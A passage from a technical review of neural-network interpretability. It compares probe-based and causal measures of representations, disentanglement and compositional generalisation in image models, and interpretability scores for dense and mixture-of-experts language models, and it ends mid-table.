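They compare this share with that of a random subspace of the same size, then subtract the result for a control task with random labels. In Pythia-1B, a language model with public training checkpoints, this measure typically peaked early in training for part of speech and then declined, while the probe's score rose and levelled off. Two networks can therefore have similar probe scores but differ in how much their loss depends on the probed directions. A low gradient does not prove that a model doesn't use those directions, because it measures only the effect of very small changes.

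### Good representations with poor readouts

A network can also need a factor and represent it well, yet make poor use of it. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, separate the two by writing a network as

$$f(x) = W\varphi(x),$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the last hidden representation and $W$ the readout that produces the answer. They freeze $\varphi$, fit a new linear probe on the network's own training data, and compare its accuracy with the network's. If the probe does better, the representation supports better answers than the readout gives.

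Chou and colleagues applied this to grokking, in which a network fits its training data quickly but does well on test data only much later. Some earlier work had attributed the delay to the network starting to learn useful representations late and suddenly. To test this, they randomly projected the representations onto fewer dimensions and found the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes stayed linearly separable at least half the time. A lower number means that the classes are more robustly separated. On test data, roughly 5–50% of the total decline in this number came before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and architecture. The representations were therefore already improving when test accuracy still showed no sign of generalisation.

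A supposed case of grokking on handwritten digits had a different explanation. The network was trained on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images, starting from unusually large weights. Before test accuracy rose, the new probe's accuracy was falling, so the representation was getting worse. The network's readout also overfitted much more than the new probe did. Both problems disappeared under standard training.

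Better performance by B on unfamiliar data therefore doesn't show that B has a better representation than A, since B may just have a better readout. If a new probe does equally well on both networks, B's advantage is probably in its readout.

### A causal comparison of two architectures

Suppose A and B both learn to output the direction a robot arm must move to reach an object. Probes read the object's position with 84% accuracy in A and 93% in B. The designers could shift each network's activations along its position probe until the probe reads the opposite half of the image, then check whether the arm's direction changes as it would if the object had moved. If it does in 80% of cases in A and 10% in B, B's higher probe accuracy is a poor reason to prefer B for understanding how the network chooses a direction.

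Such a test needs controls. Random edits of the same size show whether any disturbance would have changed the output. Outputs that should not depend on position, such as the object's colour, show whether the edit also changed other information. The edits to A and B must also be comparable in size, because B's activations may be larger. One way to match them is to change each probe's prediction by the same amount, and to report results for several sizes.

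If edits fail in B, the designers should try other layers and several layers at once, since B may use position elsewhere or recompute it. They can also replace B's activations with those from an image in which the object has moved. This doesn't require a linear direction and avoids activations that the network would never produce. If this replacement changes the output correctly and the probe's edit does not, B uses information about the move that the probe's direction doesn't capture.

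An image encoder with no task of its own has no output to check. The designers would first have to train a readout on it, and the result would apply to the encoder and readout together.

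## New combinations of known factors in image models

After training a readout on an image encoder, designers can test it on new combinations of familiar factors, such as red circles. For about a decade, researchers have tried to build image models that pass such tests by giving each factor its own part of the representation, which they call disentanglement. Their experiments test whether disentanglement improves generalisation, as designers of new architectures often assume.

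### How probes measure disentanglement

Most of this work uses variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder compresses an image $x$ into a few numbers $z$, often ten, called latents, and its decoder redraws the image from them. The encoder outputs a probability distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over the latents, and training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

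The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the distance between $q$ and a fixed distribution $p(z)$ in which all latents are independent, so it limits how much information the latents carry and pushes them towards independence. $\beta$ is 1 in an ordinary VAE and typically larger in a β-VAE.

Several scores measure disentanglement. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, use one that Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, known as DCI for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It starts from one probe per factor, for instance a linear regression with a penalty that drives unneeded weights to zero. Let $R_{ij}$ be the absolute weight of latent $i$ in the probe for factor $j$. With $K$ factors, the disentanglement of latent $i$ is

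$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}},$$

and the overall score is the average of the $D_i$, weighted by each latent's share of the total weight. $D_i$ is 1 if the latent helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's weights across latents, and informativeness is the accuracy of the probes.

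An ordinary probe score measures only informativeness. Rotating two features by 45° leaves that score unchanged but gives every probe weight the same size, so the disentanglement score $D$ falls from 1 to 0.

Researchers hoped that disentangled models would handle new combinations because there are far fewer factor values than combinations of them. The dSprites dataset, a standard collection of drawn shapes, has 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each of the two axes. These 113 values make 737,280 combinations. A model that learned each value once and combined them freely could be trained without most of the images.

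### Early results in favour

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, trained VAEs on about 55% of the combinations of known factors, leaving out small squares, for example. They then took pairs of images that differed in one factor and used a linear classifier to identify that factor from how much each latent changed. On the withheld combinations, a VAE with $\beta=4$ did much better than one with $\beta=0$. When trained on the full dataset, the $\beta=4$ VAE also did better than an untrained VAE and raw pixels.

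They also gave the encoders three new shapes (a mushroom, a rectangle and a triangle) and used a linear map to connect each encoder to a decoder trained on those shapes. The normalised reconstruction error was 0.42 for the disentangled model and 0.93 for the other.

These results are weaker than they look. Higgins and colleagues calculated the classifier scores by evaluating ten training runs three times each and discarding the lower half of the results. The classifier only had to identify which factor had changed, not its value, and the decoder never had to draw the missing combinations.

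A standard VAE decoder builds an image by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of features, and its filters have no direct information about where in the image they are. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (Watters, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) reported another encouraging result after replacing it with a decoder that copies the latents to every pixel, appends the pixel's coordinates and applies a convolutional network without any enlargement. To draw an object in the right place, this decoder needs to do little more than compare the latents with the coordinates.

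They trained both designs on images of a circle, leaving out a quarter of the possible positions, all in the middle of the image. They then encoded circles from the whole image, including the gap, and plotted the two most informative latents. The grid of positions stayed almost perfectly regular across the gap with the new decoder, but was badly tangled with the standard one. This direct comparison shows a large difference between the two architectures, although it relies on plots rather than probe scores.

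Watters and colleagues used a standard score, the mutual information gap (MIG), which compares the two latents that carry the most information about each factor. It missed the structure of a regular grid that was merely rotated, scoring it near zero, and gave a higher score to a tangled one. A linear probe would have ignored the rotation and should have worked on the combinations left out of training. But the new decoder has position built into it, so the test favours its way of separating factors. Watters and colleagues warn that the decoder could do worse on images where absolute position doesn't help, although they saw no harm on two datasets where position didn't vary.

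### Harder tests of reconstruction

Montero and colleagues suspected that earlier models had succeeded because too few combinations were withheld from training. A model that has seen nearly everything around a missing combination can succeed by imitating similar images. They therefore compared several ways of withholding data. In the easiest test on dSprites, they divided each factor into three ranges, which gives 243 combinations, and withheld one. In a harder test, they withheld every square in the right half of the image, though the models saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right. They also tested extrapolation by withholding all shapes on the right.

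The models tested were ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and the related FactorVAE, and their DCI scores varied widely. All could reconstruct images from the single missing cell, but none could draw the missing squares or extrapolate, whatever their score. The more entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones tended to draw a familiar shape there. The same pattern appeared on 3D Shapes, a collection of images of coloured objects in a room.

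A further experiment removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true value of every factor, which is a perfectly disentangled input. The decoder still could not draw the squares on the right.

Montero and colleagues then designed a task that required recombining factors, to give the models more reason to use separate ones. The model received two images and had to change one factor of the first to match the second, for example by giving an ellipse the position of a heart. The table gives the reconstruction error as a negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

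| What training left out | DCI score | Error on training data | Error on withheld data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow combination of all factors | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| A whole range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| All values beyond a limit | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The models were highly disentangled but still failed on the two larger gaps. Extrapolation is a less fair test of the idea because there are no familiar values to recombine.

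Poor reconstructions of new combinations do not show whether the encoder places them wrongly or the decoder cannot draw them, which is the question Montero, Bowers and colleagues ask in *Lost in Latent Space*. Tonnaer observed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations* that an encoder may place new combinations sensibly even when the full model gives them a low likelihood. The decoder that failed with perfect inputs makes this plausible for other VAEs too. To judge the representation itself, researchers have to test it without the decoder.

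### Probes on withheld combinations

Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, used linear probes to test generalisation to new combinations of known factors. They trained autoencoders on a random 10% of the combinations in dSprites and in MPI3D, which contains photographs of objects on a robot arm. They froze the networks, fitted probes with only 500 labelled training images, and tested the probes on the other 90% of combinations.

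Probes on the latents often did worse than probes on the layers before or after them. Raising $\beta$ made generalisation worse, and $\beta=0$ was usually best. On dSprites, none of four disentanglement scores, including DCI and MIG, correlated positively with the probes' performance on new combinations, and some correlated negatively. Nonlinear readouts led to the same main conclusions.

The best results came from a model that had to encode each image as a sequence of discrete symbols before reconstructing it. Linear probes did poorly on the symbols but well on the layer that decoded them. If B were such a model, its designers would find the generalisable information outside the layer they had designed to be compositional.

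However, Xu and colleagues' results don't isolate the effect of disentanglement. A higher $\beta$ also reduces the information in the latents, so a probe may fail because the latents have lost an object's exact position, not because separating the factors doesn't help. The neighbouring layers are also wider than the ten latents, which by itself can help a linear probe.

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, found a more favourable relationship between disentanglement and probe accuracy. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches, including β-VAEs, three disentanglement methods that learn from pairs of images, supervised networks of various architectures, and pretrained networks. The training sets contained about 30% of the images. Across the disentanglement models, DCI scores correlated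 at 0.63 with the $R^2$ of a small neural network that predicted the factors from the latents. The correlation varied between datasets and kinds of gap in the training data, and it was not statistically significant for new combinations on 3D Shapes.

The two studies varied disentanglement differently, which may explain the disagreement. Xu and colleagues mostly changed $\beta$, so disentanglement rose as information fell. Schott and colleagues compared methods with different training signals, which can improve disentanglement without reducing the latents' capacity as much. Schott and colleagues also included the test images when computing DCI scores, so a model that mixed factors only on new combinations would score lower on both measures.

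Even with this correlation, the disentanglement models generalised less well than the supervised networks. None of the 17 approaches succeeded on every kind of gap, even those with built-in coordinates or rotational symmetry. Most models did handle new combinations on 3D Shapes. Schott and colleagues suggest this is because the floor, wall and object always occupy the same parts of the image, so a model can read each colour from a fixed spot. The fixed lanes in SVG-World offered a similar shortcut.

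When only one factor had an unfamiliar value, the models predicted the other factors well, but their predictions for the unfamiliar one drifted towards its average in the training data. A network can therefore treat factors fairly separately and still be unable to extrapolate to new values of any of them.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the relationship between disentanglement and compositionality as an open debate, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes it as unclear.

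### Object-centred architectures

Slot attention divides the representation by object instead of by factor. The network keeps several vectors, called slots, which compete for parts of the image because the attention weights at each location add up to 1 across slots. After a few rounds of updates, each slot ideally describes one object. The same network processes every slot, so this design should help with new groups of familiar objects, such as a cup beside a shoe. It does not directly separate an object's colour from its shape, since both are in the same slot.

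*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* also makes this distinction, noting that tests of object-centred models have focused on objects and not on their attributes. It also reports that work by Montero and colleagues, which later included slot-based models, found that more disentanglement did not necessarily improve compositional generalisation. Success with new groups of objects would therefore be poor evidence that B can handle a red circle.

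The order of the slots is arbitrary, so researchers must match slots to objects before they can fit a probe. The same probe can then serve every slot, and each image provides several training examples. If B has slots and A has a single vector for the whole image, a probe on A has neither advantage, so the designers should check how much of B's lead in probe scores comes from the matching.

### Later layers can mix the factors again

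Montero and colleagues' decoder failed even with the true factors as input. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies how this happens in a simpler task. The network receives the coordinates $x$ and $y$ in separate units and must draw a blurred spot at that position in an $N \times N$-pixel image. The training data leave out positions in a central square, but every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ occurs elsewhere.

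For positions inside the gap, the network drew several spots. It overlaid images resembling training examples with the right $x$ on others with the right $y$. The failure did not depend on how the input encoded the coordinates. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) had pointed out that earlier negative results came from VAEs with one number per factor, and asked whether other designs could do better. Liang and colleagues encoded each coordinate as a vector in some experiments, but the networks still failed.

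They then followed the coordinates through the layers. If $J_x$ and $J_y$ are the changes in a layer's activations when $x$ or $y$ increases slightly, their factorisation score is

$$1 - \frac{|J_x^\top J_y|}{\lVert J_x\rVert^2 + \lVert J_y\rVert^2}.$$

The score is 1 if the two changes are perpendicular and 0.5 if they are identical. Both the score and the $R^2$ of linear probes for $x$ and $y$ fell fairly gradually with depth, while the layers increasingly distorted the space of positions, especially inside the gap. Good probe scores in the early layers therefore did not show that the network would draw the right image, and even the scores in later layers were only a weak sign that it might not.

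Two changes fixed the problem, one of them architectural. The network learned a separate $N \times N$ pattern for each value of $x$ and each value of $y$, and a penalty encouraged these patterns to be simple. The patterns became stripes, and the network could place a spot where two stripes crossed. The architecture alone was not enough. Without the penalty, it had the lowest error on familiar positions but the highest on new ones.

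The other fix left the architecture unchanged and added images of single vertical and horizontal stripes to the training data. When trained on stripes alone, the network drew a cross in the gap. Adding a small number of spots from outside the gap taught it to draw only the intersection. The number of images needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to $N$, compared with roughly $N^3$ for training on spots alone. Doubling the image width would require about twice as many images instead of eight times as many.

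Both fixes make the network express each coordinate in the output space, where the two have to be combined. Liang and colleagues caution that they have shown this only on a toy task. Still, the second fix means that B could generalise better because of its training data, even if A and B start with equally clean factors.

### When generalisation requires linear, orthogonal factors

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask the reverse question of what a model's representation must look like if the model generalises to new combinations. They consider a frozen encoder and a linear readout that learns $k$ yes-or-no concepts from some of their combinations. They require the readout to classify every combination correctly, whichever permitted training set it learned from. They also require it to give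 the same probabilities for each of those training sets, which they call stability.

Under these conditions, they prove that the representation of a combination $c$ must be a sum with one part per concept,

$$h_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}) \perp (u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) \quad\text{for } i\neq j.$$

Changing one concept always shifts the activations by the same amount, in a direction perpendicular to the shifts for other concepts. The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin boundary. Stability forces every training example to lie at the same minimum distance from that boundary, which determines the geometry. Conversely, a representation with this geometry is enough for a linear readout to generalise. Neither result requires each concept to have its own unit, so a rotated representation with a poor DCI score can still have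 this geometry.

A small example shows why the theorem refers to many training sets. Suppose a representation has two units and places four images as follows:

| Image | Additive representation | Distorted representation |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Blue square | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Red square | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |

With all four images in training, linear probes classify colour and shape perfectly on both representations. When max-margin probes are fitted to only three images, those on the additive representation always classify the missing image correctly. Those on the distorted representation succeed if the missing image is the red square or the blue circle, but not if it is one of the other two. Without the red circle, the boundary for colour becomes $2h_1 + 3h_2 = 5.5$. The red circle scores only $-2+3=1$, so the probe classifies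 it as blue. Without the blue square, the shape probe fails in the same way. Designers who withheld only the red square would see perfect generalisation and could wrongly conclude that the factors were additive.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealisation, and their proof covers only yes-or-no concepts and a fixed encoder. It applies only to the layer that the linear readout uses, so earlier layers can have any geometry. For linear probes to be correct on every combination, the representation needs at least $k$ dimensions, and a network in superposition has fewer.

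Real encoders only partly fit the predicted form. Uselis and colleagues tested the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on dSprites, MPI3D and a set of rendered animals. They kept only the directions that linear probes use, gave these equal variance, and measured how well a sum of one part per concept explained the result. The $R^2$ was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained encoder. The directions for different concepts had an average similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 for the untrained encoder. (Reverse predictivity gave untrained encoders the higher score on dSprites and MPI3D, but it also counts directions that no probe needs.)

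On all three datasets, when probes were trained on 10% of the combinations, encoders with a higher $R^2$ had more accurate probes on unseen combinations. Some of this correlation may arise because an accurate probe's output depends mainly on its own concept, so directions chosen from accurate probes will tend to look additive. The correlation held when text descriptions replaced the trained probes, which makes it less likely that fitting the probes produced all of it. Although the combinations were new to the probes, the encoders may have been trained on them.

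### Which inferences are justified

A clean representation implies generalisation only if it stays clean on the new combinations and the later layers preserve or use the separation. Schott and colleagues created these conditions by giving a readout the true factors and having it return them, and it reached an $R^2$ above 0.99 on every kind of gap. Montero and colleagues' decoder had equally clean inputs but had to turn them into an image, and it failed. Designers of B should therefore measure separation on the withheld combinations as well as the training data, and test the readout they want to generalise.

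Inferring a clean representation from good generalisation is harder. A model can pass a test by imitating similar images or reading a colour from a fixed spot, or because the withheld combination is easy. The inference is sound if a linear readout succeeds on all combinations with consistent probabilities, whichever permitted training set it learned from. In practice, the designers can approximate this by withholding different large groups of combinations in turn and refitting the readout each time. If B succeeds in all of these tests and A fails in several, B's last layer probably has the more orderly geometry, but the tests would not show how B's earlier layers computed the factors.

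## Dense, sparse and mixture-of-experts language models compared

Designers of image models tried to give each factor its own latent, and some designers of language models now aim for one concept per unit. They work mainly on the feedforward network in each transformer block, which expands a token's vector into a longer list of activations, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back into the residual stream. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey such designs in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They call a design intrinsically interpretable only if changing its interpretable parts directly changes the output. A unit in a feedforward network meets this condition, but a latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not, because it belongs to a separate network.

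### Why wide, sparse layers might separate concepts

If a network has to represent more concepts than a layer has units, some units must respond to several. Widening the layer removes that necessity, but the network can still spread each concept over many units. Sparse activation makes spreading costly. Anthropic's *softmax linear units* (SoLU) give a simple example. They multiply each activation by its softmax, a share of a total that the largest values dominate:

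$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

This function preserves nearly all the strength of a concept represented by one unit, leaving (4, 0, 0, 0) at about (4, 0, 0, 0). It shrinks a concept spread over four units from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A network with this function can therefore transmit a concept more strongly by representing it in its own unit.

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the router creates the sparsity. Let $a_j$ be the activations inside expert $j$, $V_j$ its output weights, and $g_j$ the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for every expert it doesn't select. The layer's output is

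$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} g_j V_j a_j = V a, \qquad a = (g_1a_1,\dots,g_Ma_M), \quad V = (V_1,\dots,V_M).$$

The layer is thus equivalent to one very wide feedforward network in which most units are off. With eight experts of 2,048 units each and two active, $a$ has 16,384 entries, of which at most 4,096 are nonzero.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that small MoE autoencoders were consistently more monosemantic than dense ones. Both were toy models trained on synthetic data, so the result may not extend to large transformers.

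### The design of MoE-X

Each expert in a standard MoE model is a small dense network, so its units can still be polysemantic. MoE-X, the design in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, is meant to prevent this. It replaces the experts' usual activation function, GELU, with ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for negative inputs. Its router also selects the experts predicted to have the fewest active units.

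Running every expert to count its active units would cancel the savings of an MoE model, so the router estimates the count. It treats the weights from input entry $x_i$ to an expert's $D$ units as draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The input to each unit is then also normal, and the expected number of active units is

$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i \mu_i x_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2}}\right),$$

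where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The router's scores tracked the true counts closely, with a correlation stronger than −0.95. Because the scores depend on the experts' weights, training also pushes the experts towards sparser activations.

With GELU, about 4,091 of the 4,096 units in the two selected experts were nonzero for a typical token. ReLU with a standard router reduced this to about 313, and the new router reduced it to 166. The drop from 4,091 to 313 overstates the change in meaningful activity, because GELU gives small nonzero outputs for negative inputs, where ReLU gives zero.

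### Two scores from chess

The main test uses 8-layer transformers trained to predict the next character in records of chess games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models never receive the board position, but researchers can work it out from the moves. Each position gives 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, devised two scores for judging SAEs on such properties. Both scores treat a unit as a classifier that answers "yes" when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. If $P$ is the share of "yes" answers that are correct (precision) and $R$ the share of true cases that the unit finds (recall), then

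$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Coverage is the best $F_1$ that any single unit $i$ achieves for a property $g$, averaged over the set of properties $G$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\;\max_{t,\,i}\;F_1(i,t;g).$$

Reconstruction allows several units to contribute. The researchers first use 1,000 games to find every unit that detects a property with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a piece is on a square whenever any detector for that property is active, then compute the $F_1$ of the whole predicted board.

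Coverage and reconstruction scores can differ greatly. Suppose a white knight stands on f3 in 400 positions, and a unit is active in 100 positions, 96 of which have the knight there. The unit's precision is 96% and its recall is 24%, so its $F_1$ is only 0.38. If three more units each detect a different 96 of the remaining cases with the same precision, the four together reach an $F_1$ of 0.96. This group would score low on coverage but almost perfectly on reconstruction.

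Coverage and reconstruction test whether a person could read the board from individual units, which an ordinary linear probe does not test. On a standard chess transformer, Karvonen and colleagues found that linear probes on the residual stream scored 0.98 on both measures. The best SAE scored 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction, and an SAE on an untrained copy scored 0.11 and 0.01. Linear probes already decoded the board almost perfectly in the standard architecture, so they would have had almost no room to show an improvement.

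The baseline $F_1$ score for a property depends on how often the property is true. A unit that is always active has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the property's frequency $p$, so its $F_1$ is $2p/(1+p)$, or 0.67 for a property that is true half the time. Since every game starts from the same position, a unit that only detects the opening could also have a fair $F_1$ for many pieces on their home squares.

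### Results on chess

The comparison matches models by their number of active parameters. The dense models have 4,096 feedforward units per layer. MoE-X and the Switch Transformer, a standard mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, have eight experts of 2,048 units each and activate two of them. The scores are for layer 6. GEGLU is another activation function, and PEER and Monet are MoE designs with many small experts.

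| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| GPT-2 design (dense, GELU) | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 | 0.214 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| Dense, GEGLU | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.209 |

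Switch already has nearly all of MoE-X's advantage in coverage over GPT-2. The changes MoE-X adds, ReLU and a new router, mainly improve reconstruction. ReLU alone raised Switch's reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829, the new router alone raised it to 0.740, and both together raised it to 0.840. ReLU helped the MoE model but lowered both coverage and reconstruction in the dense one, so its effect depends on the rest of the architecture. The large gain in reconstruction may occur because different experts detect the same piece in different positions, as in the example of the knight.

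Training explains part of the gap between MoE-X and GPT-2. The designers started MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model, a method called upcycling. They argue that training from scratch would be unfair to MoE models, because each expert processes only about a quarter of the tokens. They also trained the dense model for longer to match MoE-X's training.

| Training | Coverage | Reconstruction |
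|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X from dense weights | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X scores 0.051 higher in coverage and 0.166 higher in reconstruction than the dense model with extra training, compared with gains of 0.072 and 0.232 over the dense model without it. When MoE-X is trained from scratch, its coverage is higher than that of either dense model, but its reconstruction score is slightly below that of the dense model with extra training. The gain in reconstruction over that model therefore depends on starting from dense weights.

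In a preliminary experiment in the same paper, widening a dense GELU model's feedforward layers to 8,192 units gave a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the main comparison. The two experiments may differ in training length, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and the wide model uses twice as many active units as MoE-X. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from width rather than from the experts themselves, although an MoE model provides that width with less computation.

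### How SoLU's and Monet's designers measured interpretability

SoLU and Monet were both meant to be interpretable, yet both scored below GPT-2. Their designers had used very different tests.

For SoLU, Anthropic's researchers ran blinded tests on 60 units from the SoLU model and 60 from the baseline at each of five sizes. They spent one or two minutes on each unit, looking at about 20 text snippets on which it was strongly active, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they rated about 35% of baseline units and 60% of SoLU units interpretable. The difference was smaller in the largest models, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, where the shares were 33% and 42%.

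The activation function was only part of the cause. SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller, so the researchers added a normalisation step that restored its performance. A 16-layer model with that step but without SoLU scored about halfway between the baseline and the full design. The step may also let the network recover concepts spread across several neurons after SoLU has shrunk them, so superposition could persist in activations too weak for the raters to notice.

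Anthropic's researchers later concluded that the test was "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" aimed at monosemantic models. A unit can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active, so a design that optimises for clean strong activations may only shift the other meanings to weaker activations. Coverage is less prone to this problem, because Karvonen and colleagues found that the best threshold was usually between 0 and 20% of a unit's maximum activation. SoLU's low chess scores are consistent with mixed meanings at weak activations, but they could also reflect the difference between chess positions and English text.

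*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) builds a form of sparse dictionary learning into language model training. The model has up to 262,144 experts per layer, each intended to be monosemantic. As its main evidence, the *Monet* project page (2024) reports that manipulating experts could alter the model's knowledge of particular domains, its use of particular languages and its toxic output without compromising general performance. Unlike the chess scores, such edits test whether the model uses an expert. A group of experts could be essential for a topic even if no single unit matches a piece on a square.

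The MoE-X paper suggests, but does not test, that Monet scored badly because it builds each expert's router score from shared parts, which prevents experts from specialising independently. The paper's comparison shows that Monet's units align poorly with chess pieces, but this does not affect the results on controlling knowledge and language.

### Single-unit probes on twelve language models

*The Expert Strikes Back* probes six dense and six MoE language models with up to tens of billions of parameters. It tests 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX documents, 20 elements of computer code, and 10 simple text properties, such as whether a token contains a digit. Each probe uses only $k$ units, where $k$ ranges from 1 to 64. The units are selected in the same way as the latents in *SAEBench*'s sparse-probing test.

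If a concept has its own unit, a probe using one unit ($k=1$) should do almost as well as one using 64. MoE models often came close to their best $F_1$ with a single unit, while dense models needed more. The gap between them was largest at $k=1$ and appeared in all four groups of concepts. Dense models' scores also varied more and were very low for some concepts.

The strongest comparison is between OLMoE-1B-7B and the dense OLMo-7B, which belong to the same family. Both have about 7 billion parameters, but OLMo uses all of them for each token and OLMoE uses about 1 billion. OLMoE scored clearly higher, so total size cannot explain its lead. Models with sparser routing also scored higher. Mixtral-8x7B, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6%, though these models also differ in their training data, depth and width.

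The paper also treats whole experts as units. A language model describes what an expert does from 20 examples, and the description is scored on how well it distinguishes new examples of that expert's activity from those of other experts. Most descriptions reached an $F_1$ above 0.8. One of the failures had an $F_1$ of 0.46. Eleven of its 20 examples were the abbreviation "i.e.", so it described the expert as completing abbreviations, but the expert also completed words such as "jungle" and "Answers".

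### Scoring only the tokens an expert receives

For an MoE model, *The Expert Strikes Back* keeps only the tokens that the router sent to the expert being tested, whereas a dense layer processes every token. This can make an expert's unit look more specific than it is. If the router sends an expert only LaTeX text, a unit that responds to every closing bracket will look like a detector of LaTeX brackets. The paper acknowledges that the router has already acted as a coarse filter.

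The filter can also raise the floor. The researchers start with 5,000 tokens, half of them positive, for which always answering "yes" gives an $F_1$ of 0.67. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are positive, the same answer gives

$$\frac{2 \times 0.9}{1+0.9} = 0.95.$$

The paper does not describe any rebalancing after the filter. Choosing the best expert for each concept favours experts with such a mix, because their scores start higher.

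The filter is reasonable if the claim is about the router and the expert together, because someone studying the model can see which expert received each token. But then the score should count positive tokens that were routed to other experts as misses. The chess comparison does this by treating the units of unselected experts as zero, and its best MoE model had a coverage of only 0.428.

### Choosing the best of many units

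Coverage takes the best unit for each property, so a model with more units has more chances of a good match. The dense model in the chess comparison offers 4,096 units and MoE-X offers 16,384. As an illustration of the possible effect, suppose that none of the units has anything to do with a given property, and that their $F_1$ scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 0.05. The expected best scores are then about

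$$\mu + 3.63 \times 0.05 = \mu + 0.18 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu + 3.97 \times 0.05 = \mu + 0.20.$$

The larger pool raises the expected best score by about 0.02, although no unit in either model has learned the property. The observed gain in coverage over GPT-2 was 0.07, or 0.05 after matching the training. The 0.02 rests on invented assumptions, so it is not an estimate of the actual bias. Real units are not independent, and a standard deviation of 0.10 would double the effect. Testing on new games wouldn't remove the bias, because a unit that resembles a property by accident can still resemble it in other games.

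A larger pool can also contain more units that have truly specialised. To separate the two effects, researchers could compute coverage on random samples of 4,096 units from MoE-X and on an untrained copy of each model. MoE-X and Switch have the same number of units, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison between them. ReLU's large effect on their reconstruction scores is therefore better evidence than the difference from GPT-2.

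*The Expert Strikes Back* selects probes from even more unequal pools. For each concept and each $k$, it fits a probe in every layer of a dense model and every expert of an MoE model, then reports the best one. OLMo-7B has 32 candidate probes and OLMoE has 1,024. The paper describes a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing the best probe, so it seems to have selected and scored the probes on the same tokens.

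Small test sets make the bias worse, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few precise ones. OLMoE sends each token to 8 of 64 experts, so an average expert receives 625 of the 5,000 tokens. A quarter of the tokens are for testing, which gives an average expert about 156 test tokens and a dense layer 1,250. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points with 156 tokens and 1.1 with 1,250.

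| Model | Share of experts active | Candidates | Average test tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 312 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 78 |

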